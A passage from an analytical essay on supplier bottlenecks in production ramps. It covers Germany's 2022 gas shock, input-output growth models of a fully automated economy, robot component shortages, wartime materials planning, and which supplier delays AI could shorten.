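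Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, Brookings, 2023) examines what followed. Two of the three had been among the forecasters, so they were judging their own prediction, but the main figures are official and can be checked. Gas consumption fell by about 20%, yet the economy grew by 2% in 2022, then shrank by 0.5% in the last quarter of that year and 0.1% in the first quarter of 2023. The quarterly figures are the fairer test, because gas was still flowing for much of 2022 and the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Even these declines are much smaller than the fall of about a fifth that would have occurred if every German product had needed gas in fixed proportions.

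Even slight flexibility prevents such a collapse. Suppose gas makes up 1% of the value of everything an economy uses in production, and the supply falls by 20%. If the elasticity of substitution is zero, output also falls by 20%. Under the standard formula, output falls by 4.6% if the elasticity is 0.04 and by 0.7% if it is 0.1.

An economy can also be more flexible than any single factory in it. A plant that makes ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, can't run without gas, but a German fertiliser company can import ammonia and let its own plant close. A survey of ammonia plants would have found that gas was essential, which was true of the plants but not of fertiliser production. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) quotes the economists' conclusion that elasticities are larger for the whole economy than for individual firms. The post attributes much of the adjustment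 to high prices, which gave everyone a reason to look for savings.

Germany's experience does not prove that a missing supplier does little harm. The country replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from elsewhere, so factories never lost 55% of their supply. Part of the fall in consumption came from households that turned down their heating in a mild winter, and their gas had not been an input to production. Output in energy-intensive industries fell steeply. Real wages, which GDP figures alone don't show, had their largest fall since 1950, mostly because of high prices.

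### Time and the type of input

Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas in the same furnace, but a transmission made for a Honda in Ohio has no such substitute. This difference explains much of why the German economy barely shrank while the Japanese car plants lost more than half their output. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results support this explanation, since the customer firms they studied suffered mainly when they lost a supplier of specialised goods.

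The other difference is how much time the buyers had to find another source or change the design. The carmakers had no warning, while Germany had several months between the invasion and the end of deliveries, with warnings throughout, and used that time to fill its gas stores and arrange new terminals.

The estimated elasticities are consistent with this. In the table below, the last column uses the standard formula to show how much output a firm would lose if an input that makes up a fifth of its materials suddenly halved, while all its other inputs stayed the same:

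| Firms | Elasticity between materials | Period studied | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0 | – | 50% |
| Japanese-owned firms in the US (Boehm and colleagues) | 0.2 | Six months | 29% |
| US firms with no foreign operations (same study) | 0.42 | Six months | 18% |
| Other multinationals in the US (same study) | 0.62 | Six months | 15% |
| Firms in Japan (Carvalho and colleagues) | 1.18 | One year | 12% |

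Even if the inputs were perfectly interchangeable, the loss would still be 10%, because the firm would have a tenth less material to work with. The loss therefore shrinks fastest as the elasticity rises from zero to about 0.4, and greater flexibility beyond that helps much less.

The rows in the table also differ in the firms and inputs they cover, so they don't prove that substitution grows with time. Carvalho and colleagues assume that every input is as replaceable as every other, so their 1.18 is an average across inputs as different as cardboard boxes and engine parts. They find an elasticity of about 0.6 over a year between materials as a whole and labour and machinery, and they cite estimates from US factories that average 0.78. The comparable figure over six months was 0.03. The gap also suggests that firms adapt over time, but here too the firms were different.

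The length of the long run in a production ramp depends on the part. A carmaker might approve another firm's diode within weeks, but new landing gear takes years to certify. An aircraft assembler that plans to raise its production rate within three years therefore has to treat the supply of landing gear as fixed, even if the industry could adjust over a decade.

### Why new lines are harder to measure

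All three disaster studies measure firms that were already running, so the researchers could use each firm's history and similar firms to estimate what it would have sold without the disaster. A new line has no past output, so the obvious comparison is with the assembler's plan, though plans are unreliable, as Airbus's targets showed.

Carvalho and colleagues cite a Reuters report in a footnote that disruption from the earthquake had forced at least one global carmaker to postpone two new models. They don't estimate how much those delays reduced output, and they could not have distinguished a late launch from lower sales of existing cars using their annual sales figures.

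Supplier trouble could do more or less harm on a new line than in these studies. An assembler knows that a ramp is coming and can order early, which nobody could do for the earthquake. But a supplier in a ramp has to build new capacity, while a supplier hit by a disaster usually only has to repair a plant that worked before. A ramp that depends on a new foundry would therefore probably take longer than the six months to a year and a half that recovery took in the disaster studies.

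The official surveys have a similar gap, since they can't measure what limits production at a factory that hasn't opened. Their closest data are on construction, because a new line often needs a new building. In October 2025, 27.5% of builders in the EU said a shortage of workers was limiting their business, and 5.3% cited a shortage of materials or equipment. These figures cover houses and offices as well as factories, and leave out the months between finishing a building and receiving its machines.

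A better test would choose many launches before anyone knew how they would turn out, then record each month's output and the cause of any shortfall. Almgren's work at Volvo came close, but it covered only one company.

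## Growth models of a fully automated economy

Forecasts of an AI-run industrial base, in which AI plans production and robots do the physical work at every tier of the supply chain, come from models built on figures for today's factories, because no such economy exists whose production launches could be surveyed. Some of these models represent all suppliers with a single ratio, and others include parts as specific as the gears in a robot's joints.

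### One ratio for the whole of manufacturing

In the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots and factories could double in number once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. They assume the machines themselves are no better than today's.

Their preferred method compares the value factories add in a year with the value of the factories themselves. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion in value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. The note gives both figures in billions rather than trillions, but the ratio is the same. If manufacturers had invested all of that added value in new factories and machines, they would have doubled their capital in about two years.

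Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this two-year doubling time. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots would cost something too, but they could work through the night. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a small correction because the fastest take less. They also think that superhuman AI control might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They arrive at a doubling time of about a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the adjustment for AI control, which is also the hardest to check.

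Davidson and Hadshar's second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. That is too short for a doubling time, because today's price covers only a small share of the factory that makes the robot, and doubling every five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, and cheaper engineering and management by AI lowers it to about one. They put less weight on this method. They also conclude at one point that the first doublings would take "a few years", so their one-year figure is only a rough guide.

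Suppliers hardly appear in either calculation. When a reader complained that the estimate ignored raw materials, Davidson replied that it covered them implicitly, since the value added could come from mining as well as manufacturing. His reply holds only if mines and power stations need about as much capital per dollar of value as factories do. According to the note, one type of capital could also limit growth if its cost fell more slowly than the rest.

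### Binder's input-output model

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces the single ratio with figures for separate industries. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors and record what each sector buys from the others to make its product. Binder adds the buildings and equipment that each sector needs and how quickly they wear out.

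An invented economy with two industries shows how the method works. Each dollar of machines produced uses up 50 cents of metal. Producing a dollar of machines a year also requires 50 cents of machines, and producing a dollar of metal a year requires $1.50 of machines. To produce $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of metal a year, so it needs $50 of machines in its machine shops and $75 in its metalworks. If nothing wears out and all $100 of new machines go back into production, its capital of $125 grows at a rate of 0.80 a year. The economy can sustain that rate only if 60% of the new machines go to the metalworks.

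For the real economy, Binder starts from a material balance, which says that everything a sector makes must go somewhere:

*output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption + exports*

In symbols, with *x* as the list of every sector's annual output, this is

*x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c + e*

The table *A* gives the dollars of each input that a dollar of output uses up. *B* gives the capital that a dollar of annual output ties up, and *D* gives the yearly replacement of that capital. Binder then sets consumption (*c*) and exports (*e*) to zero and lets every sector grow at the same rate *g*:

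*x − Ax − Dx = gBx*

The left side is the output that remains after replacing used-up inputs and worn-out equipment. The right side is the new capital that all sectors need to grow at rate *g*. Only one rate solves the equation with positive output in every sector. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which the economy can grow when all sectors grow at the same rate and reinvest all net output. Dividing 0.69 by this rate gives the doubling time in years.

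To replace workers, Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central estimate and does the work of about four full-time employees because it never goes home. A $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130 workers' thinking. The table below shows how the growth rate falls as he adds each cost, using the figures he revised downwards in May 2026:

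| Cumulative assumptions | Plants used as now | Full capacity in existing shifts | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to enter service | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
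| Households consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, which means it would double every 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. The first column uses what industries actually produce with their current equipment. For manufacturing, the two middle columns use plant managers' estimates from the Census Bureau's survey, which involve guesswork.

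Tables for other rich countries give similar results. With free labour, growth averages 0.54 a year across 16 countries, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This excludes Ireland and Britain, whose data look unreliable. Energy makes a larger difference. Oil would run short after roughly one doubling of the capital stock. At costs projected for 2030, an economy run on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79. With nuclear power it would grow at 0.50.

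Robot costs also matter more than Binder sometimes suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, he writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his tables, such an increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

All these figures assume that robots use the methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and driver's cabs, substitutes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets industries go back to methods from as early as 1947 that used more workers and fewer machines. His central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This is less secure than the first set of results, partly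 because the limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

### What a construction lag does

A new machine does not start work the moment it leaves the factory, and a factory takes much longer to put into service. The effect is easiest to see in an economy with one good that serves as its own capital. Let *k* be the capital needed for each unit of annual output, and *L* the years between making a piece of capital and using it. The capital that enters service today comes from the output of *L* years ago, which was smaller by a factor of exp(*gL*). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

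*g × k × exp(g × L) = 1*

In the two-industry economy, *k* was 1.25 years. With that value, the formula gives these results:

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 52 months |

Lags slow growth without stopping it. Even with a ten-year lag, this economy would grow several times faster than any rich country does today. But as lags lengthen, better machines help less. Halving *k* doubles the growth rate from 0.80 to 1.60 when there is no lag, but raises it only from 0.38 to 0.54 when the lag is two years. Shortening the slowest building projects would help an economy more at these growth rates than at today's.

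Binder's full model has separate lags for structures and for equipment. With plants running day and night, it gives these growth rates per year:

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

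A two-year structure lag does less harm here than in the one-good economy because structures make up only about half of the capital. Each lag is also shorter than the construction time it represents. A builder who spends a year on a factory uses materials throughout the year, so the average dollar is tied up for about six months. A six-month structure lag therefore represents a one-year build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

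Binder later gave each sector its own lags, including time to commission difficult processes such as chip-making, and found a growth rate of 0.68 a year. This version assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and matches the fastest building times anyone has achieved. Binder also excludes order backlogs, so a power transformer counts as three months of work even though buyers wait years for one.

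That is reasonable for an economy whose suppliers are already growing together. A queue forms when customers want more than a supplier can make, and in steady growth every supplier has already expanded to meet demand. But leaving out queues removes much of what delays a ramp today. Alcoa quoted 60 weeks for 787 fasteners, of which the model would include only the few days or weeks needed to make a bolt.

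### Mines that take three years to build

Critics of fast doubling times often point to mines, doubting that an economy could double every year when its mines take so long to open. The reader who pressed Davidson on raw materials noted that a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and study, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction and setting up production.

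Davidson replied that the economy can double faster than every three years even if a mine takes three years to build. If robots double every year, the economy will need eight times as much mining capacity in three years, so it has to start building that capacity now. This takes a larger share of the robots' labour, which he thinks is feasible because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's capital.

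The lag formula supports him. Suppose that mines make up 2% of the capital in the one-good economy and take three years to build, while everything else is ready at once. Growth falls from 0.80 to 0.70 a year, and the economy still doubles in about a year. If the lag were 13 years, to allow for a decade of exploration, growth would fall to about 0.33. That exaggerates the slowdown, since a mining company spends most of the money near the end and some deposits are already well explored. But it shows that even a cheap input can matter if the lag is long enough.

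However, the reply assumes an economy that is already growing this way, where work on the mines opening next year began two years ago. An economy that has just acquired capable robots has no such mines underway, and any mine it starts now will take three years to produce ore. In the meantime, it would have to take metal from other uses. That could meet much of the need at first, because even in Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots are only 1.4% of output.

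### Growing in step from an unbalanced start

The von Neumann growth rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries, and today's mix is very different. People now buy mostly services and consumer goods, while a self-reproducing economy would make mostly buildings, machines and metal:

| Sector | Share of US output now | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
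| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because they use today's prices, but the change is still clearly large. Machinery's share rises about sixteenfold, so even if total output stayed the same, machinery makers would have to double their output four times to reach the new mix. All their suppliers would have to keep up.

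A sector that starts too small can slow the whole economy. In one case, the two-industry economy has the same $125 of machines, but its metalworks have only half the machines they need. It then makes $25 of metal a year, which is enough for $50 of machines, although its machine shops could make $175. By the minimum rule, the economy makes only $50 of machines, so growth falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

If every new machine goes to the metalworks and starts work at once, the imbalance disappears in 11 months, and the economy ends up only three months behind one that started in balance. But if metalworks take two years to build and none is under construction, machine output stays at $50 a year for two years, and more than two-thirds of the machine shops' capacity sits idle. An imbalance therefore does the most harm when the missing capacity is also the slowest to build, as with large forging presses.

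Binder models much of this by simulating the move from today's American economy to the fastest-growing one. He uses 71 broad sectors because the calculation is too slow with 398. No sector can produce more than its installed capacity allows, every sector needs inputs from the others, and households keep at least their present consumption. A shortage of metal or electricity therefore holds back the rest of the economy in the model.

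Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to grow. The power industry is already large, so there is less output to divert from other uses, and today's grid uses about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of annual output. Without construction lags, machinery and metals double within months, while utilities take 2.4 years if all plants run day and night and 4.3 years if they run as they do now. Average lags of four to six months raise the day-and-night figure from 2.4 years to about four. If people also reinvest only half of the economy's output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with a six-month lag, and the second takes another 2.3.

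The yearly doubling in Binder's headline therefore applies to an economy several years after full automation begins. He also expects that, at the start, investors will bid against one another for machinery and builders, prices for physical goods will rise, and the machine tools needed to make more robots will be scarce.

The simulation leaves out other causes of delay. A single planner chooses every investment and knows what every sector will need, so no supplier waits for orders from the tier above or doubts the forecast. The simulation does not test whether AI could plan a real economy this well. It also gives every sector the same lag, although a forge takes longer to expand than a sheet-metal workshop.

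### What a sector average can hide

Even 398 sectors are few compared with the millions of products an economy makes. The capital figures are coarser because they come from about 70 broad industries, and each detailed sector is given the average of its broad industry. The 2017 tables have no robot industry, so Binder assembles its inputs from other sectors, with 40% from machinery, 30% from electronics, 20% from motor vehicles and 10% from electrical equipment.

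Such a model assumes fixed proportions between sectors, which is stricter than a real economy over several years, but complete substitution within each sector, which is much looser. A shortage of one kind of gear therefore can't limit robot production in the model, because more output from the machinery sector supplies whatever the robots need, as if a lawnmower manufacturer could switch to precision gears overnight.

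Tables with more sectors might show a higher long-run growth rate, but also more bottlenecks before the economy reaches it. In Binder's comparisons, American tables with 45 sectors gave a rate of 0.54 a year and those with 398 gave 0.61, though the capital data also differed. The rate could be higher because a broad sector combines products that need a lot of capital with others that need little, and a growing economy can concentrate on the second kind.

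One reader of Binder's work suggested that advanced computer chips would be such a bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital required, so a growing economy could build extra chip plants early to offset their long lead times. He granted that the problem might be hidden within one of his larger sectors.

His argument about cost holds in steady growth for the same reason as Davidson's argument about mines. A cheap part with a long lag costs little to order early. During a ramp, even cheap parts can run short, as toilets did at Airbus.

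Binder himself applies this weakest-link reasoning to power in another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so it needs ten days to generate as much energy as went into making it. He points out that an economy running on such panels could not grow faster than the panels can reproduce themselves, even if everything else were free. The same limit applies to any essential product with no substitute, however small its share of total output.

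A slow supplier may not limit robot production for some years. Suppose the world makes ten times as much of a part as robots now need, other buyers can give it up, and its makers can expand output at only 0.20 a year while robot production grows at 0.80. The surplus lasts just under four years. After that, robot production also grows at 0.20, unless engineers remove the part from the design. The part may therefore matter to a ten-year forecast even if it does not affect a three-year one.

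Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, make a related case for studying particular technologies. They argue that GDP and similar measures can be poor guides to when a given technology will arrive, and that few people have worked out how hard each one would be to build. Binder's study of energy is the only public work they know of that does this for a world with advanced AI.

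### Counting the parts in a robot

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) divide the world's yearly output of each robot component by the number that one robot needs. Most components are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoid robots would use less than 0.1% of them.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and each humanoid needs four. Either supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoids get every reducer.

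In 2025 manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids, so the ceiling is about 30 times current output. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months. At that pace it would reach the ceiling in about two and a half years if the supply of reducers didn't grow. Denain and Rivière don't expect production to keep doubling that fast or the supply of reducers to stay fixed. Most buyers today want humanoids for research or publicity, and reducer makers are already planning to expand.

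Relieving the first shortage would soon expose others. The table below shows how much the supply of several parts would have to grow to support 10 million humanoids a year:

| Component | Humanoids that current output could supply per year | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
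| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7-fold |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 | 4-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2-fold |

An assembler that fixed only the reducer shortage would therefore double its output before reaching the next shortage. These figures assume a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current design, with about 50 actuators in each hand, could require three times as many reducers or more, and a simpler gripper would require fewer. Denain and Rivière caution that their estimates for the parts further down the table are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

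Production of reducers should be easier to expand than production of turbine castings or chips. Making them requires accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms, and Chinese makers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if capable robots caused a surge in demand.

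They compare this with earlier surges in demand. The table shows how many times larger each year's production was than the previous year's, before and after the shock:

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
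| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases considered most comparable, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The wartime governments had money and the power to convert car factories to weapons production, yet synthetic rubber still took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. Demand for robots that can do most manual work might be larger than any of these shocks, but a robot maker could not order a carmaker to hand over its plant.

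If a similar shock hit robotics at the end of 2027, the historical comparison would give 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Estimates based on parts and factories are lower. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 million to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 million to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Much of the difference comes from the first year, when manufacturers would be building capacity more than robots. A new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, and reducer makers have to expand at the same time.

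Binder's simulation has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. He considers this broadly comparable with Epoch AI's range, allowing for a delay while the first robot factories open. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two forecasts assume different workforces. Binder's robots do all the work, including building their own factories. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

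Their ceiling of 500,000 is what today's suppliers could deliver before any of them expands. An AI-run industrial base would also have to start with those suppliers, but it could grow beyond that ceiling. How quickly it could do so depends on how much of the time a reducer maker needs to expand goes to planning and labour, which AI and robots might speed up, and how much goes to waiting for machines and proving that the new gears last.

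## Which causes of supplier delay AI could remove

Suppose a tier 4 foundry needs five years to deliver more castings after an assembler announces a higher rate. The plan takes nine months to reach the foundry, and its owners spend another year deciding whether to believe it. Permits take six months, building and equipping a new hall takes 18 months, training the crew takes six, and qualifying the castings takes nine. The figures are invented, but aircraft and car suppliers have faced all these kinds of delay, and AI would shorten some far more than others.

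### Orders that pass slowly down the tiers

If AI planned production at every tier, the assembler's new schedule could reach the foundry the same day, already converted into the number of castings needed. That would remove most of the first nine months. Ordinary software could do much of this, but Boeing's system for spotting trouble among its lower-tier suppliers failed partly because some of them did not enter accurate data. An AI agent could read a supplier's stock and order records directly, if the supplier let it. Many suppliers would hesitate, because a customer that can see their costs and spare capacity can bargain harder.

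*The Defense Industrial Base Is Not Maxed Out* (Peddicord, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultancy BCG visited more than 50 American defence suppliers and concluded that about 70% of their underperformance was outside their direct control. The paper doesn't explain how BCG measured this, and BCG sells help with such problems. According to the paper, buyers caused trouble in three ways. They sent a large batch of orders at the end of a quarter and then nothing for a while. They finished drawings at the last minute, so orders went out late. They also ordered at the rate a supplier could manage today, which gave it no reason to prepare for the higher rate they wanted. A competent planning system could fix all three habits.

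The paper also suggests that better planning alone won't be enough for several weapons programmes, which need two to three times their present output. Improving operations often raises a supplier's output by 20–50% without major investment. The rest of the increase has to come from more workers, extra shifts and new equipment.

Measured results for AI in planning are mixed. AI agents beat students at the beer game, but that simulation leaves out construction and breakdowns. The economist Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in a 2025 study of US Census Bureau data that manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first, though early adopters later grew faster. Those data end in 2021, before today's AI agents existed, and cover industrial uses of AI in general. They are better evidence that factories need time to adapt than of what current models can do.

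### Forecasts that suppliers doubt

The foundry's owners may receive the plan instantly and still not believe it. AI can reduce honest forecasting errors, but an AI agent working for the assembler has the same incentive to exaggerate its forecasts as a human buyer, so the foundry's own agent would have reason to doubt them.

BCG's suppliers had practical reasons for doubt. Some had expanded for earlier surges, such as the demand for munitions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and then saw orders delayed or changed. Peddicord and colleagues recommend contracts of five to seven years to persuade suppliers to add workers and stock, and seven to ten years or more to persuade them to automate. Firms can already sign such contracts but often don't, because the buyer would carry the risk that demand falls.

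The best argument for AI here is that it could make a single plan for the whole chain practical. If one owner controlled every tier, or all the firms let one system decide, the foundry would expand because the plan required it. Someone would still lose money if the plan was wrong, but no supplier would put off expanding for fear that the others wouldn't expand.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

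The US government tried something close to this in the Second World War. It began by ranking contracts from A-1 to A-10 and telling manufacturers to complete the most urgent first. Officials gave A-1 ratings freely so that nobody could blame them for a delay, and contractors passed the ratings on to their subcontractors. Soon so many orders were rated A-1 that the rating no longer guaranteed priority. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ones.

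The next scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, asked manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks to the War Production Board, which decided how much material each could buy. The Board had too few staff to process the reports, and Time wrote in 1942 that the scheme had strangled in its own red tape. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute in January 1943 said that no one had yet found a way to collect the facts needed to estimate material requirements. Modern software could be far better at processing the reports and collecting those facts.

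The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium. The War Department, the Navy and other agencies told the Board how much they needed, and the Board divided the expected supply among them. Each agency then divided its share among its main contractors, which passed numbered allotments down to subcontractors until the numbers reached the mills with the orders for metal. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. An agency whose allotment was too small had to cut its programme at the start, rather than discover the shortage on the assembly line.

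Many historians credited the plan with a production miracle, because munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, checked the monthly figures. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. Using statistical tests, they found that growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Ammunition was the only individual category whose growth sped up between those dates, and it did so in February 1943, before the trial.

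By then the metals were no longer very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943, then fell because orders fell. In the third quarter, agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel the Board had allotted them. They also kept exaggerating their needs, requesting 27.5% more carbon steel for the fourth quarter than the expected supply. The office that allocated aircraft materials apparently kept two sets of books for its first two quarters under the plan.

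Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that munitions were slow to appear in 1942 simply because factories take time to build. They also credit profit with much of the later increase in output. Critics had accused the aluminium company Alcoa of expanding too slowly, but its output tripled between 1941 and 1943 once government contracts offered good profits at little risk. The government in effect removed suppliers' doubts by taking the risk itself.

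Their evidence can't rule out every benefit. The plan may have saved some metal, and shipyards' steel stocks fell to a low point in August 1943. But the stocks soon recovered, and by 1944 shortages of ship engines and skilled people were limiting the shipbuilding programme more than steel was. AI could track thousands of materials where the Board managed a handful, and a shortage of planners would not limit it. The wartime record suggests that this would help most with dividing up scarce supplies, and much less with building the plants that end the scarcity.

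### Scarce skilled labour

AI is most likely to remove delays caused by a shortage of skilled workers. A foundry needs months to train a crew, and the crew can leave. Once one robot has learned to clean up a casting, its owner can copy the software to a thousand others overnight. If the robots had already been trained on similar work, the foundry in the example would avoid most of its six months of training.

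In a Deloitte survey, 63% of respondents from the data-centre industry called a lack of skilled labour their top challenge. AI can help with part of this shortage before robots are ready, because factories also lack people who can diagnose faults. For example, badly written pallet-loading code can stop an automated machining cell, and AI agents can already repair such code.

Robots that can do the physical work need gears, screws and motors, so using them to make up for a shortage of welders could create a shortage of robot joints. That shortage would probably be easier to fix, since a gear factory can add machines faster than a country can train welders. Knowledge that nobody has written down is a harder problem. An experienced foundry worker may know from the look of the metal that a pour will fail. Robots would have to learn this by making bad castings, as people did, although every robot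 could then share the lesson.

Tesla's attempt to automate the Model 3 line in 2017 and 2018 is a warning against optimism, but a limited one, because those machines followed fixed programs, while the robots in an AI-run industrial base would by definition be able to adapt.

### BYD and making parts in-house

A company can also reduce its dependence on suppliers by making more of its parts itself. BYD, the Chinese carmaker, began as a battery manufacturer in 1995 and makes its own batteries, motors and many of its power chips. When the bank UBS took apart a BYD Seal saloon in 2023, it estimated that BYD had made about 75% of the parts itself.

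BYD sold about 600,000 battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2021, 1.86 million in 2022 and 4.27 million in 2024. Much of that growth came during the chip shortage, when other carmakers were closing lines. This is good evidence that a carmaker that owns suppliers can increase production very quickly. It doesn't show how much owning them contributed, because BYD also benefited from Chinese subsidies, low prices and booming demand.

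The approach takes a lot of labour and capital. BYD had more than 900,000 employees by late 2024, more than any other carmaker, though some of them make electronics for other companies. If its sales fall, it has to pay for idle battery plants as well as idle assembly lines.

BYD also still needed some outside suppliers. It had to build its own ships when there were too few vessels to carry its exports, and in 2026 rising memory chip prices pushed up the price of its driver-assistance systems. Each time BYD takes a part in-house, it no longer has to contend with that supplier's doubts, but it then depends on that supplier's suppliers. AI could extend the strategy by making it cheaper to manage many different trades in one company. Bringing work in-house does not by itself make the parts fit, though, as Boeing found after buying Vought's fuselage plant.

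### Building plants and machines

AI could shorten construction by designing the plant quickly, ordering materials in the right sequence and running robots through the night. Halving the time seems plausible for an ordinary factory building. The fastest builders already work much faster than average, so AI might save a good deal of time just by spreading their methods.

The foundry also needs machines, including furnaces from a maker that has suppliers of its own. A heavy forging press takes three to five years to arrive, and its frame needs castings or forgings so large that few companies can make them. Using more robots to build the foundry won't make the press arrive sooner.

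Much of a long lead time is spent waiting in a queue, which machine makers could prevent by expanding ahead of demand. But the first generation of robot factories would have to join the existing queues or outbid the buyers already in them.

AI may therefore save more time by changing what the plant has to make. It could search many more designs than people can to find ones that don't need a huge forging. In aircraft, though, qualifying the new design may use up the time saved on the press.

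### Process and test time

Physics sets a minimum time for some steps. A single-crystal turbine blade has to cool slowly, and a chip needs months of processing. This delays a new plant's first output but doesn't limit its eventual production rate, because the owner can run more furnaces in parallel. An AI-run industrial base with plenty of capital would handle slow processes fairly easily, as long as it started early.

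Durability tests are harder to speed up. If a robot gear has to survive 10,000 hours of use, testing it takes nearly 14 months, even running day and night. Testing 100 gears at once gives a better estimate of how many will fail, but takes just as long. Engineers can shorten the test by raising the load or speed, provided the gear still wears out in the same way as it would in service. AI could help them choose those loads and speeds, detect wear earlier and use simulation to decide which tests are unnecessary.

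How far simulation can help depends on how well engineers already understand the way a part fails. It may be enough for a small change to a familiar steel bracket. It looks less promising for faults like those in the 787's wing joint, Pratt & Whitney's metal powder and the Bronco's roof, which were discovered late. Better AI might have predicted some of these faults, but it would have needed data on materials and processes that the companies had not collected.

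AI is more promising for reducing inspection delays. Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 castings, of which ten are bad, and an AI camera system catches nine of the ten while wrongly rejecting 1% of the good ones. Inspectors then have to recheck about 109 castings instead of 10,000. That is an excellent result for decorative brackets, but the system could not be the only check on engine discs, because it missed one bad part.

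Test scores can also overstate how well inspection software works. In 2025, MVTec, a German company that sells such software, released a harder set of test images showing eight kinds of object, some under changed lighting. On older sets, the leading programs all scored so well that they often differed by less than a percentage point. On the new set, they averaged below 60% on a measure of how accurately they outlined defects. Newer models may do much better, but a foundry would still need to test them on its own castings under its own lighting.

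### Legal approval

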